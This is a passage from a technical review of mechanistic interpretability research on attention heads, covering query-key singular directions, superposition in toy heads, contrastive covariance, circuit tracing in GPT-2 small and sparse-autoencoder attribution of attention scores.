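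Franco and colleagues found that alignment persisted under most of the changes they tried. They varied the number of features from 10 to 30 in ten dimensions, the relative weight of the two losses over two orders of magnitude, the number of keys, and the random seed. Alignment also persisted with rotary position embeddings in a small test. In that test, the head used the parts of its query-key space that rotate slowly with distance for features whose targets did not depend on position, and the part whose rotation had the matching frequency for a distance-dependent pair.

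Making features rare did break the alignment. By default each feature was active 52% of the time, so a typical token contained about ten of the 20. The alignment disappeared once that probability fell to about 3.8%. At that level a given query feature and key feature coincide in roughly one comparison in 700, or about 1.5 times per training batch, and the researchers attributed the failure to too few examples. A language model trains on far more data, but many of its features are also far rarer than 3.8%. Models most readily put rare features in superposition, so it would be useful to know whether longer training restores the alignment.

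The sweep over head dimension used dimensions of 10, 8, 6 and 4, always with four attended pairs. Even the head of dimension 4 had a singular direction pair for each attended pair. A separate experiment raised the number of attended pairs above the head dimension, using between five and ten pairs with a head of dimension 5. The pairs with the highest targets kept their own singular directions, while those with the lowest targets all shared the direction pair with the smallest singular value. A head of dimension 10 with up to 20 pairs behaved the same way. The head could not distinguish the features that shared a direction pair, and it sometimes matched a query feature with another feature's partner.

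Two feature pairs can safely share one direction pair if the first has positive readings on both the query and key sides and the second has negative readings on both, because matches then score positive and mismatches negative. With three feature pairs, two must have the same sign. Because the score table is rank one, the product of those two pairs' match scores equals the product of their mismatch scores, so at least one mismatch scores no lower than the weaker match.

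The researchers correctly note that most singular directions still corresponded to one feature, but most features could share a single direction. Suppose a head of dimension 5 has ten feature pairs to attend to, and four of its five direction pairs (80%) each correspond to one feature pair. The other six feature pairs, 60% of the total, then share the fifth direction pair.

This also affects a sign of alignment that researchers look for in real models. In the run with four attended pairs, when a query and key contained just one of them, one singular term supplied nearly all of the key's score advantage over the other keys. The size of that term tracked the strengths of the two features. When no attended pair was present, the contributions were spread over many terms. In an overloaded head, however, one large term could come from any of the pairs that share it, so researchers would see the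 same sign but couldn't tell from it which feature was present.

### Two variables in one narrow head

Lee and colleagues gave an attention head a retrieval task. The head receives 16 items, each containing one of ten labels (the "payload") and two hidden codes, $z_1$ with $r_1$ coordinates and $z_2$ with $r_2$. It also receives a selector containing the same two codes as one of the items, and it must attend to that item and output its label. Each coordinate is +1 or −1 in one version of the task and is drawn from a normal distribution in the other.

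Fixed random matrices, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the items and $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the selector, map the codes into a 32-dimensional space, and some noise is added. The features therefore stay fixed during training, and only the head learns. The trained heads had dimension 8, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 2 and 6, or dimension 16, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 4 and 12.

To find which part of a head's query-key space handles $z_1$, they used a method they call contrastive covariance:

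1. Take a query vector $q$ and construct two keys for it. In $k^+$, the value of $z_1$ matches the query's. In $k^-$, it differs. Both keys contain the same randomly drawn value of $z_2$.
2. Over many such triplets, average the matrix $q\,k^{+\top}$ to get $C^+$ and the matrix $q\,k^{-\top}$ to get $C^-$.
3. Subtract. Whatever $z_2$ contributes is the same in both averages, so it cancels, and $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$ contains only the effect of matching $z_1$.
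4. Take the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares is the estimated rank of $z_1$, and the corresponding singular vectors span the subspaces for $z_1$ among the queries and among the keys.

For independent coordinates, the algebra reduces to

$$\Delta C \;\propto\; W_Q B_1 A_1^\top W_K^\top ,$$

which has rank $r_1$ if the head preserves every coordinate of $z_1$. The same steps with the roles exchanged give the subspaces for $z_2$.

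The method recovered both ranks correctly as long as $r_1 + r_2$ fit within the head dimension. It also recovered the shape of the codes. For a three-coordinate code of +1s and −1s, the keys and queries projected onto the recovered subspaces formed the eight corners of a cube. To test whether the head used these subspaces, the researchers swapped the parts of two items' keys that lay in them. Swapping the parts for both codes moved all of the attention from the correct item to the other one. Swapping the parts in random subspaces of the same dimension moved much less. This control is weaker when $r_1 + r_2$ is close to the head dimension, because a random subspace that large contains almost all of the key.

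Once $r_1 + r_2$ exceeded the head dimension, the recovered ranks no longer matched the true ones. The paper's interaction matrix, $G = B^\top W_Q^\top W_K A$, shows why. Here $A$ and $B$ join the matrices for the two codes, and $G$ is a feature-pair table whose rows and columns are the individual coordinates. In the version with normally distributed codes, heads with dimension at least $r_1 + r_2$ had a strong diagonal, so each coordinate in the query interacted with its counterpart in the key. Smaller heads also had sizeable entries off the diagonal, with coordinates of $z_1$ interacting with coordinates of $z_2$.

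The diagonal affects how features should be counted. The researchers designed two variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, but the heads split them into $r_1 + r_2$ separate coordinates, all of which had to fit in the head. Counting only $z_1$ and $z_2$ as features would suggest that a head of dimension 8 always had ample room.

Subtracting the covariances cancels $z_2$ whether or not it shares dimensions with $z_1$. Someone who ran the method only for $z_1$ would therefore get a subspace labelled "$z_1$", with no warning that $z_2$ also affects scores through the same directions.

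The mixing would not be apparent from the head's performance either. Accuracy was 99% except for heads of dimension 8 on the normally distributed codes, where it was about 85%. Heads of dimension 8 therefore reached 99% on the +1 and −1 codes, even with 12 coordinates. The researchers suggest that the softmax makes this possible, since the right item only has to score clearly above the other 15.

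### Crowding in the residual stream and crowding in the head

The two sets of results are consistent if we distinguish the space where the features are represented from the space where the head compares them, because features can be crowded in either space without being crowded in the other.

| Experiment | Space the features live in | What the head must match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues, one pair | 20 features in 10 dimensions | 1 pair, head dimension 10 | Clean |
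| Franco and colleagues, overloaded head | 20 features in 10 dimensions | Up to 10 pairs, head dimension 5 | Strongest pairs clean, weakest mixed |
| Lee and colleagues, short codes | 14 coordinates and labels in 32 dimensions | 4 coordinates, head dimension 8 | Clean |
| Lee and colleagues, long codes | 22 coordinates and labels in 32 dimensions | 12 coordinates, head dimension 8 | Mixed |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that narrow heads are easier to attribute. The 12 coordinates and ten labels fit easily into 32 dimensions, so a wide enough head could have read every coordinate separately. The mixing arose because the head had only eight dimensions in which to compare the 12 coordinates.

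We can work out how much mixing a given rank forces. Suppose a head must match $n$ query features with their $n$ counterparts, and every match scores 1. If its rank is $d$, the root-mean-square size of the mismatched scores is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

For 12 features, this is 0 at rank 12, 0.21 at rank 8, 0.43 at rank 4 and 1 at rank 1, where the mismatches are as large as the matches. Garg and colleagues use a stronger result by Alon, which shows that any low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal also has a large off-diagonal entry.

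The bound assumes that all the matches matter equally. A head could avoid mixing by ignoring some features, which may be why the two overloaded heads failed differently. Franco and colleagues set targets that declined from one pair to the next, so the head could keep the pairs with the largest targets and drop those with the smallest. In the retrieval task, every coordinate of a code helps equally to identify the right item, and the mixing spread across all of them.

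A head's rank should be compared with the number of features it must distinguish. If a head has only one pair of features to match, most of its 64 dimensions are unnecessary, and reducing the rank to one loses nothing. If it has 12 pairs to match, reducing the rank makes each remaining direction harder to name.

However, this is not a hard limit on what a head can do. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, considers $m$ items, each of which should attend to one partner. When every item has its own input dimension, a single head can pick out all $m$ partners with a head dimension that grows only as the logarithm of $m$. The construction gives each key a random list of +1s and −1s and gives the matching query the same list. Two identical lists of length $d_k$ have a dot product of $d_k$, while two unrelated ones typically reach only about $\sqrt{d_k}$. Each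 of the head's dimensions therefore splits the items at random into a positive half and a negative half, so I would not expect anyone to find a name for such a dimension.

Adler found that when there are more items than dimensions to represent them, the head dimension needed, summed over heads, is about $1.19\, m \log m / d_{\text{model}}$, where $d_{\text{model}}$ is the width of the input. Several small heads also outperformed one wide head with the same total dimension. With 256 items in 32 dimensions, a single head missed the accuracy target at every size tested, while groups of smaller heads reached it. Narrow heads helped because each had fewer partners to find and so less interference to overcome.

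Even these heads probably each handled more items than they had dimensions. The fitted trend gives about 20 heads for 512 items in 32 dimensions, or roughly 26 items per head if the items are split evenly, and the median head dimension across the main experiments was 11. Making heads narrower therefore helps attribution most when other heads take over enough of the items.

### What the toy models leave out

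Both studies of feature directions trained one head at a time. In the autoencoder, the feature directions could adjust to suit that head. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of a single layer together have 768 query directions and 768 key directions, while the residual stream has 768 dimensions. Later layers also read from that stream. Heads can share features, but one head may use a feature that another ignores, and then features cannot overlap anywhere without interfering with some head.

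The features in both studies also occurred independently, unlike features of real text. If two features nearly always appear together, a head gets almost the same scores by reading either, so training does little to make it separate them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines how such correlations shape superposition. It distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one, which matters for attention heads because their query and key readings are linear.

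The contexts were also short, with four keys in the default autoencoder runs and 16 in the retrieval task. A mixed head that reliably selects the correct item over 15 wrong ones might not do so with several thousand wrong ones.

Finally, every feature in the toy models had a label. To use contrastive covariance, a researcher must know which variable to change before finding its subspace, and Franco and colleagues could recognise alignment because they had the feature directions to compare against. In a language model, an interpreter has the singular directions but has to work out what they represent.

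## Single directions and small subspaces in trained models

Researchers can split a trained head's weights into small pieces, find which pieces the head relies on, and look at the text where those pieces matter, even without labelled features to check against. Much of this work uses indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Earlier research on GPT-2 small identified several kinds of head that take part. Duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) detect that "John" has appeared before. Inhibition heads such as 8.6 and 8.10 steer name-mover heads such as 9.9 away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name.

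### Channels between heads

To see how the inhibition heads influence head 9.9, Merullo and colleagues split the OV matrix of each inhibition head, which determines what the head writes, into 64 rank-one components. They then measured how well each component's output matches what head 9.9 reads, using the composition score from the 2021 framework paper:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2\rVert_F}{\lVert W_1\rVert_F\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F},$$

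where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For whole heads, this score was too noisy to tell known partners from random pairs. For single components, one component stood out in each inhibition head. In head 8.6, it scored five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head 3.0 communicated with the inhibition heads through two components.

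They also tested whether these components matter when the model runs. Their "inhibition score" is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the best-matched component from one inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7–14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the best-matched component in every inhibition head, the score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so these few directions preserved almost half of it. When they instead kept only the component with the largest singular value, the score fell to 0.04, which suggests that a component's size in the weights is a poor guide to its importance.

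In IOI sentences, pushing head 8.10's output one way along the direction it writes to made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and pushing it the other way made head 9.9 avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Merullo and colleagues also gave the model lists of 3 to 20 objects, each followed by the same list with one object missing, which the model had to supply. Moving along the single direction could send head 9.9's attention to the first or last object but not to those in between. With three inhibition components together, they could send it to each object, and the three-dimensional space divided into a region for each position in the list. These regions began to break up at about nine or ten objects. The direction was therefore part of a larger system for indexing lists, though two-name sentences alone would have suggested that it only distinguished the first name from the second.

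The method found no such channel for key composition, in which an earlier head writes something that a later head reads into its keys. When previous-token head 4.11 wrote for induction head 5.5, no single component stood out. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) did find a link by comparing whole 64-dimensional subspaces. Its measure adds up the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, giving every direction equal weight. Previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 scored among the highest for overlap with what induction heads read into their keys. This suggests that the connection exists but is spread across many directions, as one would expect for induction. However, the measure uses only weights, so it can't show how many of the shared directions the model uses.

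These results concern how heads write. An inhibition head may write its message along one direction while head 9.9 reads along 64.

### How many direction pairs a score uses

Franco and Crovella studied how heads read their inputs by splitting each attention score into its 64 terms. Besides the single pair in head 4.11, they found about six pairs that inhibition head 8.6 used consistently. Name mover 9.9 used a larger set, with certain pairs recurring. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as one would expect of a head that has to check whether two tokens match in every respect. The counts were also small on 256 passages of general text, so the small counts weren't specific to IOI.

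These heads need not have a low-rank $W_{QK}$. In head 8.6, the singular vector pairs that mattered were not simply those with the largest singular values. When a head was not attending strongly to any token, it used an entirely different set of pairs.

The counts also depend on a rule for discarding "noise". Some of the 64 terms are positive and others negative, and Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are always the largest positive ones, just enough to reach the full score. Suppose a score of 10 consists of the terms 10, 6, 3, −5 and −4. The last four add up to zero, so Franco and Crovella would discard them and conclude that the head used one direction pair. But removing the feature that produced the 6 would reduce the score to 4.

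Applying this rule to random numbers shows how far it produces small counts on its own. Suppose the 64 terms are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. If their total is one standard deviation above zero, the rule keeps about 4 terms. It keeps about 9 at two standard deviations and about 15 at three. We would therefore expect a count of "20 or fewer out of 64" even from a head with no sparse structure.

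Other, more convincing evidence suggests that the sparsity is real, although the exact counts aren't very informative. The same six pairs appeared in prompt after prompt, which wouldn't happen if the terms were random, and the same rule gave very different counts for heads 4.11 and 3.0. The random-rotation test by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, described earlier, also showed that the concentration depends on the particular singular directions.

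If one direction pair produced all of head 4.11's attention scores, the head would have rank one and could only put the keys in one order or its reverse. To attend from position 5 to position 4, the head needs position 4 to score higher than position 5, since a token can also attend to itself. To attend from position 6 to position 5, it needs position 5 to score higher than position 4. One pair could manage this only if consecutive queries had opposite signs and the key readings alternated in sign while growing in size, as in 1, −2, 3, −4. It seems more likely that the dominant pair supplies most of the score while other terms help to separate neighbouring tokens. A pair can supply most of the score without determining attention, because a term that raises every key's score equally has no effect on attention.

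### Tracing what changes the attention

A newer method avoids this problem by measuring effects after the softmax. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, call it ACC++, an improved version of their "attention-causal communication" method. It has four steps:

1. Choose a head and two tokens, where the head attends strongly from one to the other.
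2. Write the residual stream at the query token as a sum of the outputs of earlier components: the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLP layers.
3. Project each component's output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has about 7,500 of them.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then remove candidates from the largest down until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

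The method finds key-side signals the same way, except that it removes each candidate from every earlier token at once, because those tokens compete for attention.

For the estimate in step 4, the method uses integrated gradients, which scales all the scores up from zero and adds up each candidate's influence along the way. If $C_{ij}$ is the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention to token $j$ when the scores are at a fraction $t$ of their final size, the contribution to the attention on token $s$ is

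$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt .$$

The bracket is the candidate's contribution to the chosen token minus its average contribution to all tokens. If a candidate adds 5 to every score, the bracket is zero.

Most of the signals used only one singular direction across IOI and two other tasks, in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. This is partly a result of the method's design, because every candidate starts with one direction, and a signal has more only if the method selects the same component along several. The count is also per signal, so if ten earlier components each contribute along a different direction, the head uses ten directions even though each signal uses only one.

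For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to, or 12.5% for 20 tokens. Removing the signals brings the attention below this threshold, but they need not account for all of it. Removing them often changed performance on IOI substantially, while removing random signals had a much weaker effect.

### What the interpretability test measures

Franco and colleagues then tested whether the signals could be described in words. A query direction affects attention only in combination with a key direction, so they first paired each signal with the direction on the other side that it interacts with most strongly. They searched 10,000 text samples for the token pairs that scored highest along the two directions. One language model was given the top 40 examples and generated a short description. A second model was given the top 20 mixed with 20 random examples and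 classified each by whether it fitted the description. A signal passed if the second model accepted top examples significantly more often than random ones, after a statistical correction for testing thousands of signals.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals in the test | 13,406 | 15,316 | 22,223 |
| Signals that passed | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| Median accuracy of the descriptions | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
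| Median share of top examples accepted | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Franco and colleagues adapted their procedure from Paulo and colleagues, who had reported a median accuracy of 0.76 for SAE features. The GPT-2 small result looks respectable by comparison, since nobody trained these directions to separate features. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and an SAE feature involves one token at a time while a signal involves two.

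The last two rows also show how loose the descriptions were. A description with an accuracy of 0.70 that fits 85% of the top examples (17 of 20) must also fit about 45% of the random ones (9 of 20). Such a description would usually pass, because a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. For Gemma-2 2B, the corresponding share of random examples is about 60%. Passing therefore shows that a signal's strongest examples share something that a model can put into words, but not that the description is precise.

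Passing the test also doesn't show that the direction reads only one feature, because the test compares the strongest examples with random text and leaves out everything in between. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, a head reading along $f_1$ gets 1 from that feature and −½ from each of the others. If all three reach similar strengths, the highest-scoring examples would all contain $f_1$ on both sides, and a description of $f_1$ would pass easily. The other two features would still affect the head's scores in ordinary text. A direction can pass even if most of what it reads on most tokens comes from features that the description leaves out.

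A failed test is equally hard to interpret. The direction might mix several features, the feature might be one that people have no word for, or the describing model might have missed the pattern. Rotary position embeddings, which Pythia and Gemma use but GPT-2 small does not, may also contribute to failures. ACC++ handles them by rotating each token's vector before comparing it with a fixed set of singular directions, so the same feature can give different readings at different positions. This would make a description based on content less accurate. The three models also differ in other ways, including size, so this is only one possible reason for the lower pass rates.

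One description has support from outside the test. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", ACC++ found a signal from inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, and a language model described the signal as the second element in a parallel pair or sequence. The signal's top examples came mostly from code, mathematics and science, such as the "2" in a second array's name or the "Y" of a coordinate that follows an "X". Merullo and colleagues had studied the connection between the same two heads with quite different methods and also concluded that it carries relative position. This agreement would be hard to explain if the signal were an arbitrary mixture.

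This description covers only part of what head 9.9 does. The head relies on the "second item" signal when the indirect object comes second, as Kelly does here. When the indirect object comes first, the head still finds the correct name, but the signals it receives at the same token point in a very different direction, with a negative cosine similarity, and have vaguer descriptions, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". An explanation that is correct for one sentence can therefore fail for another that differs only in the order of two names.

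A single feature can also spread over several singular directions. Franco and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found more than one signal for the word "Dallas", each covering slightly different uses of it.

### Features with one, three and ten dimensions

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts with a named property and looks for its directions, rather than finding directions first and then naming them. It studies Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct with the same method that Lee and colleagues tested on toy heads. The rank of the difference between the averages for matched and mismatched pairs again gives the number of dimensions the property takes up.

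They looked first at "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, the difference had rank one in every case. That sounds like strong support for single-direction features, but the design makes this result likely. All the queries used for "fruits" ask about fruits. If the remaining variation in the queries has nothing to do with the remaining variation in the keys, then

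$$\Delta C_{\text{fruits}} \approx \bar q_{\text{fruits}}\,\big(\bar k_{\text{fruits}} - \bar k_{\text{other}}\big)^\top ,$$

where the bars denote averages. The right-hand side is one column times one row, which has rank one however the model represents fruits. The five categories together span a five-dimensional subspace, which is a better measure of what the head needs in order to tell them apart.

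The second experiment used prompts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then asked which box held one of them. A head could find the right box by its place in the order or by the identity of the object. The researchers isolated order by shuffling the boxes while keeping the requested object the same, and isolated identity by comparing the requested object's box with the box of a different object. Order usually had rank 2 or 3 and identity rank 9 or 10.

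The low rank for order is more informative than the low rank for categories. The queries covered nine positions, which could have taken up eight dimensions, but the model fitted them into two or three. None of those dimensions stands for a single position such as "third box", because all nine positions share them. We therefore have to interpret the small subspace as a whole, as with the three inhibition directions in GPT-2 small. Identity needs more dimensions, since objects don't fall into a simple order.

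To test whether the heads use these subspaces, Lee and colleagues repeated the swaps they had tried on the toy heads. Swapping the category parts moved much more attention than swapping random five-dimensional parts, but not all of it. In the box task, swapping order or identity alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. So the real heads, unlike the toy ones, must also use something else.

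This method can show how much of the attention score the two subspaces leave unexplained. Lee and colleagues split each query vector into a part in the order subspace, a part in the identity subspace and a remainder, then calculated how much each part adds to each token's score. In the example they present, identity contributes more than order, and a visible share of the scores comes from the remainder. The order part also favours one wrong box and the identity part another, errors that could be easy to miss in the final attention pattern. However, the split isn't unique. If the two subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever comes first, and identity has an advantage because its subspace has more dimensions. With only one example, we don't know how large the remainder usually is.

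This approach gives more reliable labels than ACC++ because the researchers built the contrast to isolate the property they named. However, it finds only the properties they look for. Order and identity together take up about 13 of the 128 dimensions in a Llama head, and the method leaves the rest unlabeled.

### Nearly rank-one heads that follow position

Some heads come close to having a single direction for a reason that has little to do with content. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed distance back, for example always to the previous token. They identified these heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens each. A head qualified if, on average, it gave at least 10% of its attention to tokens at one particular distance, from 0 to 4 tokens back.

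They then collected the query and key vectors for all the tokens in a text, before the rotary position embeddings act on them. In these heads, the queries, the keys or both were almost rank one, with one direction accounting for more than 90% of their squared length on average. The heads' weight matrices and the residual vectors entering the heads had much higher rank. The low rank arose from how the two combine. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, token embeddings all lean towards a common direction, and these heads pick out that direction. In Qwen, a large constant offset has a similar effect.

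If every token produces almost the same query and almost the same key, content can't decide where the head attends. What remains is the rotation, which depends on the distance between the two tokens. The score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes a sum of waves,

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \sum_{l} A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big),$$

where the $\theta_l$ are the fixed rotation speeds and the sizes $A_l$ and shifts $\varphi_l$ are nearly the same for all tokens. The faster waves add up at one distance and partly cancel at others, so the head attends at that distance.

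As a check, Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens. The heads still attended at the same distances, mostly with more than half their original strength and often with as much or more.

Suppose an analyst found such a head's dominant query direction and collected the text with the highest readings along it. If the tokens with slightly higher readings happened to be punctuation marks, the analyst might label the head "looks for punctuation". That label would be wrong even though the direction does dominate the queries, because all tokens have nearly the same reading along it and the small differences hardly affect the attention. Before naming a dominant direction, it therefore makes sense to check how much its readings vary from token to token and whether the attention pattern stays the same when the content is random.

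### When an effective direction is not the one the model uses

Experiments that change activations raise a further worry. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argued that changing a direction can alter a model's behaviour as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose that direction $a$ varies with a feature but no later component reads it. Direction $b$, at right angles to $a$, strongly affects later components but stays constant across ordinary inputs. Neither carries the feature to the output. Now take the direction halfway between them, $v = (a+b)/\sqrt2$, and copy its reading from one prompt into another. If the two prompts differ by $\Delta$ along $a$, the change to the activation is

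$$v\,\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,(a + b).$$

The copy has moved $b$ by $\Delta/2$, which never happens in ordinary text, and the output changes as a result. The experimenter would conclude that $v$ carries the feature, but the intervention created a new connection.

In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions reported in practice were artefacts of how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The first point matters for distributed representations, since a direction that the model uses can easily have a part that later components ignore. But the arithmetic above still holds, so a successful intervention isn't enough to show that a direction carries a feature in normal use.

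Merullo and colleagues responded to the objection by swapping the inhibition directions between matched sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the average gap between the model's scores for the two names and made the model switch to the other name in 35% of cases. They compared this with two results from Makelov and colleagues, one for a baseline (−8% and 0%) and one for a direction optimised for the task (111.5% and 45.1%). The swap had a strong effect, but so would swapping an illusory direction.

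Their other evidence is a better answer. They found the directions by matching weights, without searching for whatever changed the output most. The inhibition heads also write along these directions in ordinary runs, and deleting that output weakened the inhibition. A direction like $b$, which never varies in normal use, would fit this description only if another component cancelled what the heads write.

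The objection has less force for attention scores themselves. A singular direction with a nonzero singular value lies entirely within the subspace the head reads, so it can't contain a part like $a$ that doesn't affect the score. The terms in the decomposition also add up exactly to the head's score. The category directions in Llama are fairly safe too, because they come from differences between actual keys, which cancel any component that all keys share.

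Removing a direction can't show whether it was named correctly, because this removes everything the model has stored along it. If a query direction reads both "second item in a pair" and an unrelated feature that overlaps with it, deleting the direction shows that the head needs at least one of them, but not which. Separating them requires changing one feature while leaving the other in place, which is possible only if the features can be told apart before the head combines them.

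## Splitting attention scores among sparse autoencoder features

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get the dictionary of feature directions they need to tell features apart before a head combines them. In QK attribution, they use this dictionary to write the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features, then calculate how much each pair of features adds to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in July 2025, after others had run smaller trials in 2024.

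### From two vectors to a list of terms

The method has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the residual stream that the head reads.
2. Write the query position's vector as $x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q$ and the key position's as $x_k = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$, with the constant $b$ (the SAE's bias) and the errors $\varepsilon$ as before.
3. Multiply the two sums out through $W_{QK}$.
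4. Sort the resulting terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the third step gives

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \underbrace{\sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_k) + \sum_j a'_j\,(b+\varepsilon_q)^\top W_{QK} d_j}_{\text{one feature with a bias or error}} + \underbrace{(b+\varepsilon_q)^\top W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_k)}_{\text{no features}} .$$

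Suppose a rank-one head attends from a first name back to a title such as "Aunt". In the table below, the numbers in brackets are the head's readings of each part, and each cell is the product of two readings.

| Query side | "Title before name" (3) | "Capital letter" (1) | Bias (−0.5) | Error (0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First name" (2) | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 8 |
| "French text" (0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
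| Bias (0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Error (−1) | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | −1 | 1 | **8** |

The query readings add up to 2 and the key readings to 4, so the score is 2 × 4 = 8, which is also the sum of the 16 cells. The largest cell has a natural interpretation, which is that a first name attends to a title. The second largest in size, −3, has none, because one of its two factors is an error term. Without the two error terms, the score would be 3 × 3.5 = 10.5, so an explanation that used only the named features and the bias would overestimate the score.

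An analyst can also report only the row and column totals. *Copy Suppression* (2023) splits the query side of a GPT-2 small head this way, with whole attention heads and MLP layers in place of features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) lists the features that matter on each side separately. Such lists are much shorter than a list of pairs, but they don't show which features work together. For example, a two-by-two table with 2 in each diagonal cell and 0 elsewhere has the same row and column totals as a table with 1 in every cell, although the first has rank two and the second has rank one.

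Normalisation complicates the method because most models divide each residual vector by a measure of its length before it enters an attention head. For a given text the divisor is fixed, so we can divide every part of the vector by it and the terms still add up to the score. But removing a feature changes the divisor. If two features at right angles have strengths 3 and 4, the vector has length 5, and the first feature's strength after division is 0.6. Without the second feature it would be 1. So a term's size doesn't exactly equal the amount the score would fall if the feature were removed.

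Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate feature-pair tables from weights alone. Without a text there is no divisor, so they normalise each feature as if it were the whole vector. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave similar feature rankings to skipping normalisation, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. The correlations suggest that the choice between these two approximations has little effect on the rankings, but they don't show how closely either one matches the scores in real text.

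Rotary position embeddings require a separate feature-pair table for each distance between tokens, but the terms still sum to the attention score for any two positions. Kamath and colleagues describe the method for attention without rotation and expect the basic idea to carry over. They leave position out of their account of induction, though they note that a name preceded by several titles should attend to the most recent one.

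### Early trials in GPT-2 small

The cleanest tables came from hand-built features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by its indirect object, its subject and the order of the two names. To get a feature for "the subject is John", they averaged a head's activations over the prompts with that subject and subtracted the average over all prompts. The query and key then had three features each, giving nine pairs. Many pairs contributed almost nothing to the attention score, and the few that mattered were those that earlier research on the task would predict. But this method can only find interactions among the three properties the researchers chose.

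In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used SAEs instead. They gave the model the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", induction head 5.1 attends to the earlier "M". The largest terms in this attention score paired "Web" features on the query side with "the previous token was 'Web'" features on the key side. This pairing is one entry on the diagonal that Olah describes for induction heads.

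Ge and colleagues also studied head 1.1, which attends to square brackets whatever the current token is. They traced this mainly to a constant term that interacts with the bracket features. A list of key features, without any query features, is therefore a complete explanation of where such a head attends.

### What carried the scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, took the attention patterns as given. For the text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends at "Aunt", the graph could show only that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues first calculated how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, then split the attention scores of the heads that contributed most.

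The completion takes two steps. Some heads first move information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. Most of their scores come from interactions between "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side. Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", combining a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To make the model forget the name in the test described earlier, the researchers had to remove the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the inputs of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, because freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number needed by more than half. The test is good evidence that the heads rely on this key feature, but it can't show which query features the key feature interacts with, because removing a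 key feature deletes a whole column of the table.

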